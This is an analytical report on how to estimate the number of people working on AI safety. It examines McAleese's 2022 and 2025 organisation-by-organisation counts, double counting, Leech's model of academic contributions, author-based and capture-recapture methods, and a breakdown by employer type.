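Publications help most where there is no usable staff page. For the 2022 count, McAleese wrote *AI safety scraping scripts* to collect author names from three places. Google DeepMind tagged its safety publications, so he could collect those and count the unique names. For OpenAI, he downloaded the list of publications, marked by hand which ones concerned safety, and added authors the script had missed. On the Alignment Forum, he counted everyone who had written a post.

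An author isn't necessarily a full-time safety researcher. Someone who helped with one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on speech recognition appears once in an author list, just like the person who led the project. People who build tools for experiments, or whose employer doesn't publish their work, may not appear at all. Author lists are therefore better for finding names than for estimating full-time equivalents.

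They also overlap with the other sources. A commenter on McAleese's post looked at eight people who had written top Forum posts of 2022 and found that four or five already belonged to an organisation McAleese had listed. Paul Christiano, for example, was at the Alignment Research Center, and Victoria Krakovna was at DeepMind. McAleese then removed the overlap, which left the 80 people in his "Other" row.

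He did something similar for governance with Google Scholar, though he later used the profiles mainly as a sign of growth. About 45 researchers had tagged their profile "AI governance", but only about 8 were outside the organisations he had already listed. Adding all 45 would have inflated his non-technical total of 86 by more than 40%.

### One person at several organisations

Rice lists 199 people who have had positions at two or more organisations. Christiano is listed at ten, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at seven each. These 199 people appear 494 times across the organisations' lists, so adding up the lists would overcount by 295, almost as many as the 347 FTEs Hilton got from the whole database.

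Many of these people changed jobs. Nine of them appear under both OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Accurate end dates would remove those duplicates, but not the ones for people who hold several roles at once. Some of those roles involve little or no research. Elon Musk appears under OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, appears under the last two.

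A person can also be listed twice under different names. "Beth Barnes" and "Elizabeth Barnes" have separate entries, both linked to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and are almost certainly the same person. AI Watch's repository has a check for different names with the same surname at one organisation. A second check finds the same person listed twice with the same job title, and a third finds anyone listed in two current positions at the same employer, usually because nobody entered an end date for the old one after a promotion.

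None of the three checks catches someone with open positions (those with no end date) at two employers. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and nobody records the departure, each record looks fine on its own. Grouping open positions by person alone would find these cases, but someone would then have to check which were real second jobs.

Newer lists still have this problem. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, by a contractor who worked on the 2026 headcount for MATS, reports that the name Nick Fitz kept appearing, with senior positions at Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. Ryan Kidd, of MATS, explained that Fitz had funded many safety organisations and that funders often take leadership or advisory roles. A count by organisation could record Fitz as four people, though his advisory work might add up to less than one full-time job.

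McAleese's two lists give a number for each organisation but no names, so nobody can tell how many people they count twice. The 2025 list, for example, risks double counting because it has one row for the London Initiative for Safe AI and its related programmes, and separate rows for Apollo Research and MATS, which are hosted in the same shared office. The simplest safeguard is to keep a private list of names and give each person one FTE to divide among their employers. This takes longer than copying numbers from team pages, but it is manageable for a field of one or two thousand people.

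### AI search tools and the organisations they miss

For his 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked whether the staff numbers also came from Gemini, but McAleese had visited the websites himself and made intuitive guesses. Using the tool only to find organisations was sensible, because a false lead wastes a few minutes, whereas a made-up staff number could go straight into the total.

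It doesn't help with organisations the tool never finds. One commenter thought that dozens were missing, and McAleese said he hadn't come across the ones the commenter listed. The reader who had asked about Gemini, a university researcher in technical safety, suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes that call their work "responsible AI". Whether the American programmes belong in the count depends on the definition, but a search for "AI safety" may not find them at all.

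China is the clearest gap. McAleese's 2025 list has five Chinese entries totaling 45 FTEs, about 4% of the overall total: a group at Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Concordia AI, the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. The list counts 10 FTEs for the last of these, but *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* found that it is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own. People at the member institutions do its work, so a better count would replace the 10 with the relevant researchers at each member, found through staff pages and publications in Chinese.

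## Adding up organisations one by one: the 2022 and 2025 counts

McAleese reached both totals the same way. He listed the organisations he knew of, gave each one a number of FTEs, added the numbers up, published the list, and changed it when readers found mistakes. He posted the first count on 28 September 2022 and the second on 27 September 2025. Since he published every row, anyone can redo the sums. There are several errors in them, though none big enough to change the headline totals.

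### The 2022 list

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese made one table for technical research and another for non-technical work. Each row has a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating that reflects how much information he had. The 22 technical rows add up to 277 and the 13 non-technical rows to 86, which makes 363. (He added up the bounds as well, which gave 140 to 761.)

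The 400 that people quote comes from rounding 277 up to 300 and 86 up to 100. This adds 37 people, more than McAleese counted at any single organisation. Rounding up is defensible because he thought he had probably missed some groups, but the unrounded total of 363 is better for comparing his list with others.

Six rows account for nearly half of the 363:

| Row | Estimate | McAleese's confidence |
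|---|---|---|
| Other (people outside the listed organisations) | 80 | medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | medium |
| DeepMind, technical | 20 | medium |
| OpenAI, technical | 20 | medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | high |

No other row is above 10. McAleese gave 12 of the 22 technical rows a high confidence rating, but those 12 are mostly small groups and make up only 86 of the total of 277. This pattern is hard to avoid because staff pages work best for small nonprofits.

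### The "Other" row

The largest row covers 80 independent researchers, trainees and students rather than the staff of one organisation. McAleese looked up each Alignment Forum author by hand, removed those who worked at organisations on his list, and counted the rest. He added the row on 2 October 2022 to replace separate rows for independent researchers and "other" people.

Lotka's law, which McAleese fitted to the Forum's authors, gives a rough check on this row. With about 80 people who have one post each, the formula predicts around 115 authors in total. If the formula fits well, he removed about 35 people as duplicates and kept the other 80. That seems plausible, though it means some 70% of the Forum's authors worked outside the organisations on his list.

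The row is still the weakest part of the count. Its range, 15 to 150, accounts for 29% of the gap between the technical table's summed lower and upper bounds. It also counts each person as one FTE.

McAleese didn't apply all his corrections throughout the post. A second table, which he used to chart the field's growth, still lists 50 people for the Alignment Forum, 30 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its rows add up to 237 technical researchers in 2022, 40 fewer than in the main table.

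### What readers changed

Nearly all the corrections came within four days. The comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* record most of the changes to the non-technical table, so readers can reconstruct how the original 93 became 86.

| Non-technical row | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | deleted |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | deleted |
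| GoodAI | 10 | moved to the technical table |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 5 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | absent | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | absent | 5 |
| Other | absent | 10 |
| Four rows with no recorded change | 28 | 28 |
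| **Total** | **93** | **86** |

The four unchanged rows are the Georgetown think tank CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts. CSET had 10 in both versions, and the comments record no change to the other three. If those three also started at their final values, the first column adds up to the 93 that the main critic gave.

The total fell by 7 because McAleese took 40 FTEs out of the table and added 33. Of the 40, 15 came from the two initiatives he deleted after finding no full-time researchers at either. Another 10 were at GoodAI, an AI company. The critic had pointed out that GoodAI's research plan didn't mention policy, so McAleese moved its whole row to the technical table, where those 10 are still counted.

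The critic's own total was about 55, 31 below McAleese's 86. About 11 of the 31 come from rows they argued about directly, mainly CSET, where McAleese kept 10 and the critic wanted "a few". Another 10 come from raising OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each. A different reader had said OpenAI had more than five people in non-technical work, but nobody gave a figure of 10. The last 10 come from the new "Other" row, which the critic thought should be about 4. So roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from increases that were made after the critic's first comment and had fairly little evidence behind them.

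The technical table went through the same process. A reader doubted that MIRI had 15 full-time researchers. McAleese checked its website, found a leader and nine research staff, and cut the estimate to 10. The same reader thought the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had perhaps four people doing technical alignment work. McAleese found 12 people on its pages, nine of them scholars or affiliates, and left the estimate at 10.

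Estimates for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, differed widely. McAleese first estimated that it had 30 full-time safety researchers. A reader estimated "maybe 6", counting only people whose work looked like alignment research. McAleese then found 40 people on the centre's website: 8 researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He was willing to treat students and interns as full-time researchers, but he doubted that all 40 worked there full-time and thought he had already counted some of them through the Alignment Forum, so he settled on 25. Most of the disagreement is about graduate students, and the website could not resolve it.

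He also deleted his rows for Meta and Google Brain because he knew too little about them. Leaving an organisation out of a sum has the same effect as entering zero, which is a poor guess for a large AI company. A low number with a wide range would have been more accurate and would have let readers see where the count was uncertain.

McAleese made the last change in February 2023, adding two university groups that a commenter had suggested in December: the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, with 3 people, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, with 2. The total of 277 is therefore slightly newer than its label of September 2022, and would be 272 without these groups.

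### The 2025 lists

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese started a new pair of lists. He put the technical workforce at 604 active FTEs and the non-technical workforce at about 500, and rounded the sum to 1,100. Ten rows make up about a third of it:

| Row | List | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, technical | technical | 50 |
| European AI Office | non-technical | 50 |
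| Anthropic | technical | 40 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | non-technical | 40 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do | technical | 31 |
| Google DeepMind, technical | technical | 30 |
| Apart Research, which runs research hackathons | technical | 30 |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | technical | 29 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | non-technical | 25 |
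| UK AI Security Institute, governance | non-technical | 25 |

Five organisations have active rows in both lists: OpenAI, DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each row is supposed to cover different staff, so this isn't necessarily double counting. Adding its two rows together makes the UK institute the largest employer in the count, with 75 FTEs. MIRI is also in both lists, but McAleese recorded its technical work as closing in 2024 and its advocacy as starting that year, so the active total excludes its 10 technical FTEs and includes its 5 non-technical ones.

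The 2025 tables replace the ranges and confidence ratings with a founding year and a category for each organisation. The technical table also includes a closure year for those that have closed. The new columns are useful for measuring growth, but readers can no longer tell which numbers McAleese looked up and which he mostly guessed.

Of the 114 rows in the two tables, 62 have a multiple of five, when about 23 would by chance. An entry of 31 for METR or 29 for Goodfire looks like a count from a team page, whereas 50, 25 and 10 look like round guesses. Rounding alone would have little effect on the total. If each of the 62 true values were within two of the number McAleese entered, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would typically be off by about 11. The total could be further off if the errors went in the same direction, for example if he tended to guess low for big companies.

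The categories are less dependable than the totals. McAleese named miscellaneous technical research, language-model safety and interpretability as the top three categories by both number of organisations and FTEs. Adding up the active rows again gives the same top three by organisations, but by FTEs the largest categories are miscellaneous research (190), interpretability (122) and evaluations (100), followed by language-model safety (82). Evaluations are easy to overlook because only three organisations do them, but one is the UK institute.

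Each organisation also gets only one category. McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, though Anthropic does several kinds of safety research. Putting them under language-model safety instead would have changed the totals from 122 for interpretability and 82 for language models to 82 and 122. To show which kinds of research are short of people, the list would first need to split the large organisations across categories.

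The 2025 lists have no "Other" row. In 2022 the two "Other" rows held 90 people, a quarter of the total. The nearest equivalents in 2025 are entries for two individual researchers, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, at one FTE each. There were still other independent researchers in 2025, but apart from these two entries McAleese counted only organisations.

### Two versions of the 2025 table

McAleese published the 2025 post on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but the technical tables differ in their figures for Apart Research. The Forum version lists the organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that the duplicate was a mistake and that he would remove it. The LessWrong version now has a single row of 30 FTEs, so he seems to have made a new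 estimate when he removed the duplicate.

| Technical table | Effective Altruism Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 10 and 40 | 30 |
| Number of rows | 70 | 69 |
| Total printed under the table | 645 | 645 |
| Total in McAleese's text | 645 | 629 |
| Actual sum of the rows | 649 | 629 |
| Active total in his text | 620 | 604 |
| Actual sum without the three closed groups | 624 | 604 |

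In the LessWrong version, the table's rows add up to 629 FTEs, which matches the text. Subtracting the 25 FTEs in the three entries that McAleese marks as closed (MIRI's technical work, the Future of Humanity Institute and New York University's Alignment Research Group) gives his figure of 604. The line under the table still gives 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, and the text still refers to 70 organisations, 67 of them active, although the table has 69 and 66. In the Forum version, the rows add up to 649 FTEs, but the total printed below them is 645.

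This report cites the LessWrong version as "the 2025 count". The two versions' totals, 604 and 620, both round to the headline figure of 600.

The non-technical figures have a smaller, unexplained mismatch. The table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, but McAleese's text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. One copy of the Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also gives 49 and 500, while another has 45 and 489, so he evidently updated the text without updating the table. He had told one reader he would add more AI companies to this list, which includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic. He also offered to lower the Leverhulme Centre's figure of 25 FTEs. A few additions and one or two cuts could easily produce a net gain of four organisations and only 11 FTEs, but that is a guess. The overall total is about 1,100 with either figure (1,093 or 1,104).

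These slips are minor, and most would disappear if the printed total came straight from the spreadsheet. Readers could find the slips only because McAleese published his rows. He also linked to his spreadsheets and the code behind his graphs, which is more than most estimators in this field have done.

### What the sum measures

A technical safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised a more basic problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the 2025 count is really "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and that McAleese was presenting it as the number of people working on AI safety. Some employees of safety organisations do other things, which makes the count too high, while much safety work happens at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, which makes it too low. He expected the undercount to be larger, and said he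 could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area.

McAleese agreed, saying that he was estimating the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone his count leaves out, who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category to deal with this.

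The researcher's label doesn't fit the whole list, however, because the total mixes whole organisations with estimated parts of others. McAleese seems to have counted more or less everyone at groups like METR. At DeepMind he counted the teams he thought worked full-time on safety, and at broad policy institutes he guessed a fraction of the staff. The critic is still right that people are missing, because McAleese counted a safety researcher in an ordinary university department or product team only if he listed their employer.

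The errors in existing rows go both ways. The same researcher thought his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had 10. The Leverhulme Centre's 25 might shrink to about 6 if the count covered only work relevant to the most transformative AI. Checking more rows could therefore raise or lower the total, but adding missing organisations could only raise it, which is the best reason to expect a more complete count to exceed 1,100.

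It is hard to infer from the lists how much higher the true number is. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, and in 2025 he put it at over 100. The commenter thought this was because he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. Projecting the same pattern onto the present suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher than his estimate of 604 technical FTEs, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

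McAleese accepted that including more organisations was part of the reason. The rest came from a change in his model. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, while in 2025 he gave each one its present size for every year of its existence. This raises the 2016 figure without raising the 2025 figure, so the commenter's calculation overstates the undercount by an unknown amount. The range might still be about right, but the revisions aren't good evidence for it.

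After McAleese replied, the researcher from Berkeley clarified that he meant both people who split their time and researchers who work more or less entirely on AI safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. An organisational count would miss this second group even if every row were correct.

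## Estimating researchers outside safety organisations

Most of the people missing from McAleese's lists are probably academics. A typical one would be a professor who has spent ten years making neural networks harder to fool but has never called the work AI safety, and who works in a large computer science department that no estimator would think to list. Some engineers at ordinary companies are probably missing too.

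Some academics are only starting to move into the field. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), by a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, mentions one faculty member there who was thinking about existential safety and wanted to design a course on it, and four more who were starting to learn about it. A strict FTE count would probably have put each of the five close to zero.

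### University groups, China and "responsible AI"

Estimates can be wrong even for a well-known safety group if it belongs to a university. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whereas one of the centre's own researchers estimated 18 and McAleese's 2022 list gave 25. The difference between McAleese's two lists suggests that the centre shrank by 60%, but the later figure may be too low.

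The insider's 18 is the best of the three numbers, though it is one person's estimate. Raising every university entry by 80% to match it would be a mistake, because the Leverhulme Centre's entry seems to be too high. Emailing each university group to ask for its technical FTEs would improve the count more.

Some of the Chinese groups that the same researcher thought were missing openly call their work AI safety. One, in Beijing, has a web address containing the words "AI safety and superalignment". Superalignment means aligning systems much more capable than people. Searching in Chinese should turn up more such groups, but an estimator would have to check whether they share staff with the Beijing institutes already on the list.

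Researchers in American "responsible AI" programmes, such as the one at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center, are harder to count, because universities use words like "responsible" and "safe" for many kinds of research. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* pointed out that funders had supported safety research for years at places like the University of York's safe autonomy lab, and through Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Little of this research concerned human extinction. The commenter expected most new academic money to go to similar work: getting current systems to follow their trainers' intentions, responsible use, and hazard analysis like that done on aircraft before they fly.

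### Leech's model

Listing all these people by name would take a very long time. The alternative is to start with everyone in a neighbouring field and estimate what fraction of their work is relevant:

relevant researchers = people in the field × share of their work that is relevant

Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, estimated the number of researchers outside safety organisations in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He wanted to know whether academics in neighbouring areas contributed as much as "EA safety", his term for the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and independent researchers. He counted university groups that already belonged to this community, perhaps a third of it, as EA safety to avoid counting them twice.

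His field was academic computer scientists working on AI, of whom he estimated there were 84,000 to 103,000. To get the relevant share he used four quantities:

- *C*, the share of AI work that is on capabilities
- *S*, the share that is on short-term safety
- *CS*, the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- *SL*, the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

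The relevant share, *SR*, is then

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

The first term covers research meant to make AI more capable that also makes it safer. Robustness is an example, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and not very useful. The second covers work on the safety of current systems. Both terms contain *SL*, so the whole estimate depends on how much of today's safety research will help with far more advanced AI. Leech called the assumption that at least some of it will transfer the "mid-term safety hypothesis".

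Finally, he discounted for usefulness, assuming that a unit of neighbouring academic work was 80% less effective than one aimed directly at advanced AI. He described this discount as deliberately harsh. He also left out industry, non-technical academics, and the benefits of having senior people who can supervise students. Even so, he concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as EA safety's. He had high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular estimates, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs.

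### Halving and doubling the shares

Leech entered his four shares in a linked spreadsheet and asked readers to replace them with their own. The values below are illustrative and are not his. Suppose 80% of the field's work is on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, with 10% for each of the two overlaps. The relevant share is then

(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.013

or 1.3%. In a field of 90,000 people that makes 1,170 relevant researchers, or 234 after the 80% discount. The next table changes one quantity at a time.

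| Quantity changed | Researchers if halved | Researchers if doubled | Discounted, if halved | Discounted, if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SL*, overlap of short-term and long-term safety | 585 | 2,340 | 117 | 468 |
| *CS*, overlap of capabilities and short-term safety | 810 | 1,890 | 162 | 378 |
| *S*, share of work on short-term safety | 945 | 1,620 | 189 | 324 |
| Usefulness (20% in the baseline) | 1,170 | 1,170 | 117 | 468 |

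The estimate depends much less on field size than on the shares and the usefulness figure, particularly if those are all wrong in the same direction. Using 84,000 or 103,000 people instead of 90,000 gives 1,092 or 1,339 researchers. Halving all four rows at once gives a discounted total of 29, and doubling them gives 1,872, which is 64 times as many. Two people who disagree about academia could therefore both use this formula in good faith, with one finding about 30 missing researchers and the other finding more than everyone on McAleese's lists.

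Anyone using the method for a workforce count should leave out the discount. McAleese didn't mark down researchers at listed organisations for working on unpromising ideas, so 234 discounted academics can't sensibly be added to his 604 technical FTEs. The 1,170 is closer to the right unit, but it is only in FTEs if all 90,000 people do research full-time. If they spend 40% of their time on research and the rest on teaching and administration, the figure falls to 468. (Hilton adapted the method for his 2023 estimate and got a mean of 580 technical FTEs, more than twice what either of his other two methods gave.)

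### The dispute over what the work is worth

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote the most influential reply. He gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the value-weighted work. He also noted that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, followed by two EA safety contributions from a single year that seemed more important.

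His 70% implies a discount. EA safety had about 110 researchers, according to an annual literature review for 2019 that Leech cited. If those 110 did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else combined did the equivalent of 47 EA researchers' work. Divided among the illustrative 1,170 academics, that is 4% of an EA researcher's contribution each, so the discount would be 96% instead of 80%.

A 30% share for academia is still of the same order of magnitude as 70%, which is nearly all that the post's headline claimed. The two men disagreed much more about how useful an average academic is than about whether academia as a whole contributes something substantial. Leech replied that he had used headcounts because they were easy and that weighting by value would clearly be better. The nine examples were only ones he had come across. He thought the underlying disagreement might be about how well general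 AI research skills transfer to alignment, and he had tacitly assumed that they transfer fairly well.

Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, was unsure how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI, and would not have been surprised by a loss of 10% or 98%. With the illustrative numbers, a 10% loss leaves 1,053 effective researchers and a 98% loss leaves 23. A different commenter argued that EA safety research nearly always does more for safety than for capabilities, while most academic AI research is neutral or favours capabilities. This is a reasonable objection to treating the first term of the formula as a pure benefit, because a robustness result that helps with safety may also bring dangerous systems closer.

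A reader who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics thought the post had missed a great deal of safety work at companies, such as building checks for scans of the wrong body part, which can make a model fail. The same reader believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions was irrelevant to existential safety, because it aims to make users trust a model and reveals little about how the model works. Together, these comments suggest a larger neighbouring field with a smaller relevant share. Leech agreed that industry was more significant, although it published only about a tenth as many papers as academia.

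Benjamin Todd accepted the central point but said it applied to most problems. Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare, where huge numbers of academics study animals but nobody concludes that farmed animals get plenty of attention. If every cause gets similar help from neighbouring fields, counting that help does not change how the causes rank. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. Extra direct work makes less difference if outsiders are already solving much of a problem, but 80,000 Hours tries to account for this when it scores solvability, so counting the outsiders under neglectedness as well would penalise the problem twice.

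This is a good defence of using narrow counts to rank causes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people work on AI safety. Leech replied that the absolute level matters too, because safety researchers would plan differently if they expected thousands of academics to join them.

### Krueger's objection to counting only direct work

David Krueger, an academic whose group has 7 people on McAleese's 2022 list, objected to the rule used in Hilton's 2023 estimate, which counted only people working "directly" on existential risk. He argued that it left out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it included. He added that nobody knows which research reduces the risk most, and that what agreement exists may partly come from members of a small community talking mainly to each other. More AI researchers were becoming concerned independently, and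 he worried that such a count would make them feel they didn't belong.

The worry about belonging is about how people publicise a number, and explaining what the number covers would address some of it. The point about indistinguishable work is more serious for an estimator. If two people write equivalent papers on interpretability, and only one of them mentions extinction in her grant application, there is no good reason for a count of research capacity to include only one of them. Motives are also hard to check. One person who spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites could summarise the work quickly but had trouble telling why anyone had done it.

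Krueger and Shlegeris can both be right. As Shlegeris suggested, people who care about advanced AI may choose different problems from people who don't, but when two people work on the same problem, their reasons for choosing it matter much less. It seems best to judge relevance by technical content, using topics narrow enough to separate, for example, reverse-engineering a network from drawing a heat map that reassures its users.

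An estimator could use a random sample of AI papers to estimate the share relevant to safety, instead of guessing four shares. If 13 papers in a sample of 1,000 were relevant, the share would be 1.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.0%. In a field of 90,000 researchers, that would be 540 to 1,800 people, assuming that relevant papers take about as much labour as other papers. Readers would still disagree about borderline papers, but they could all examine the same ones.

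### Counting authors

Bibliometric researchers already sort papers by topic on a much larger scale. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, draws on hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, concludes that safety remains a very small part of AI research despite fast growth. Estimating the number of researchers from these article data takes several more steps.

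More recently, a language model classified every paper accepted at the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 through 2026 by title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. For 2026 alone the share was 8.3%. Applying 8.3% to a field of 90,000 gives about 7,500 people, over six times the illustrative 1,170. The classification was meant to be broad, and it doesn't account for whether a paper will help with far more advanced systems, as *SL* does in the formula. The three conferences may also attract more safety papers than AI research as a whole, and many of the authors work at organisations McAleese already listed.

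When a topic is rare, even a low error rate can inflate the count considerably. If 4 papers in 100 are about safety and a classifier wrongly accepts 2% of the other 96, it adds nearly two false positives for every four real safety papers.

Even a perfect list of papers would give authors, not FTEs. The number of distinct authors in a year is

distinct authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

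and the number of FTEs is that figure multiplied by the average share of the year each author spent on safety. Suppose there are 1,000 safety papers with five authors each, and the average author appears on 1.25 of them. That makes 4,000 distinct authors. If they spent a quarter of the year on safety, they come to 1,000 FTEs. At a tenth of the year it would be 400, and at half it would be 2,000. Paper databases have no record of how people spend their time, so an estimator would have to survey a sample of authors.

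Leech's count provides the only available figure, a rough one, for the share of authors who are full-time researchers. He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and to his knowledge 37 of them (39%) were full-time. If the same share of the 80 people in McAleese's 2022 "Other" row had been full-time and the rest had done no safety work, the row would have been 31 and his technical total 228 instead of 277. These lower figures are probably too low, since Leech may not have known about everyone's job and part-timers do some work, but 80 was almost certainly too high.

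Author counts can also be out of date or misidentify people. A paper from early 2026 mostly describes work done in 2025, and its authors may have changed fields since. Databases can merge two researchers who share a name, especially if they have a common Chinese surname, or count one researcher twice if they publish under two spellings.

These counts also miss people who don't publish. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the time it takes to write papers discourages safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon from publishing. Leech had several times met academics who were interested in alignment but had left no public evidence of it, so neither staff pages nor paper databases would identify them.

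### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can estimate how many researchers a list has missed:

estimated total = (people on list 1 × people on list 2) ÷ people on both

McAleese's 2022 data allow a rough estimate of this kind for governance. The organisations he named had 76 non-technical researchers, and about 37 of the 45 people with "AI governance" Google Scholar profiles worked at organisations on his list. If those 37 were all among the 76, the estimated total is 76 × 45 ÷ 37, or about 92. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives 86, so by this test the non-technical list missed few people.

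The result for technical research is very different. The named organisations had 197 people, and about 35 of the Alignment Forum's estimated 115 authors worked at them. That gives a total of 197 × 115 ÷ 35, or about 650, compared with his figure of 277.

Neither estimate is reliable, because the method only works if being on one list doesn't affect someone's chance of being on the other. Independent researchers post on the Forum partly because they have no employer to publish their work, so the overlap is small and 650 is probably too high. People who tag themselves "AI governance" are more likely than others to work at a known governance organisation, so 92 is probably too low. The professor who has never used the words "AI safety" isn't on any of these lists. To include her, the second list would have to cover people whether or not they use the label, such as everyone who published at a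 large machine learning conference that year.

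## Dividing the count among companies, nonprofits, universities and governments

A safety researcher's employer affects what they can study and publish. In a February 2025 hiring notice, Google DeepMind said its safety team could do research that would be hard outside a frontier AI company, because it has the newest models and a lot of computing power. Researchers at nonprofits and universities usually have less access to both, but they don't need an AI company's permission to publish an unflattering result about its models. Dividing the count by employer is also useful to funders, because a grant can pay for one more researcher at a small nonprofit, whereas the big companies can already afford to hire more.

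McAleese sorted the organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* by research topic. Sorting them by employer takes a rule, because some could go in two places. The split below puts each row in the first group that fits:

1. Frontier AI companies, plus Meta
2. Government: bodies that a state runs
3. Universities: groups that professors or students run at a university, whoever pays for them
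4. Start-ups: all other businesses
5. Nonprofits and independents: everyone else, including people who work alone

Each row goes into one group whole, and the three closed groups stay out.

| Employer | Technical rows | Technical FTEs | Share | Governance rows | Governance FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies and Meta | 4 | 90 | 15% | 2 | 20 | 4% |
| Government | 2 | 51 | 8% | 3 | 85 | 17% |
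| Universities | 17 | 136 | 23% | 4 | 53 | 11% |
| Start-ups | 11 | 73 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nonprofits and independents | 32 | 254 | 42% | 36 | 331 | 68% |
| **Total** | **66** | **604** | **100%** | **45** | **489** | **100%** |

Nonprofits are the largest group in both lists. In technical work, nonprofits and independents have 254 FTEs, nearly three times as many as the four companies. About a third of these, 83 FTEs, are at five organisations that mainly train, host or support other researchers: Apart Research, MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI, and PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for people from other disciplines. Without these five, nonprofits and independents would have 171 of 521 technical FTEs, or 33%, and the companies would have 17%.

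The totals for two of the smaller groups depend heavily on one organization each. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 of the 51 technical FTEs in government, and the interpretability company Goodfire has 29 of the 73 at start-ups. Start-ups and big companies together have 163 technical FTEs, about 27% of the technical list's total.

### Rows that could go elsewhere

The university group has the most doubtful cases. It includes Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (5 FTEs), whose members are students rather than employees, and the Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems (5), which could also be classed as an independent institute. Roman Yampolskiy (1) is a professor, though McAleese lists him as an individual. Moving all three out of the university group would lower its total to 125, or 21%.

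The university total could also be too low. Jacob Steinhardt runs a research group at Berkeley (9 FTEs, under universities) and co-founded Transluce (15 FTEs, under nonprofits). Counting Transluce as part of the Berkeley group would raise the original university total to 151, or 25%. A bigger problem is that anyone who works for both could be counted in both sectors.

David Krueger's row lists 15 FTEs at Cambridge. The reviewer biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, place him at the University of Montreal. They also list him as a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute and the founder of an organisation called Evitable. His row belongs under universities with either affiliation, but the figure of 15 may be out of date.

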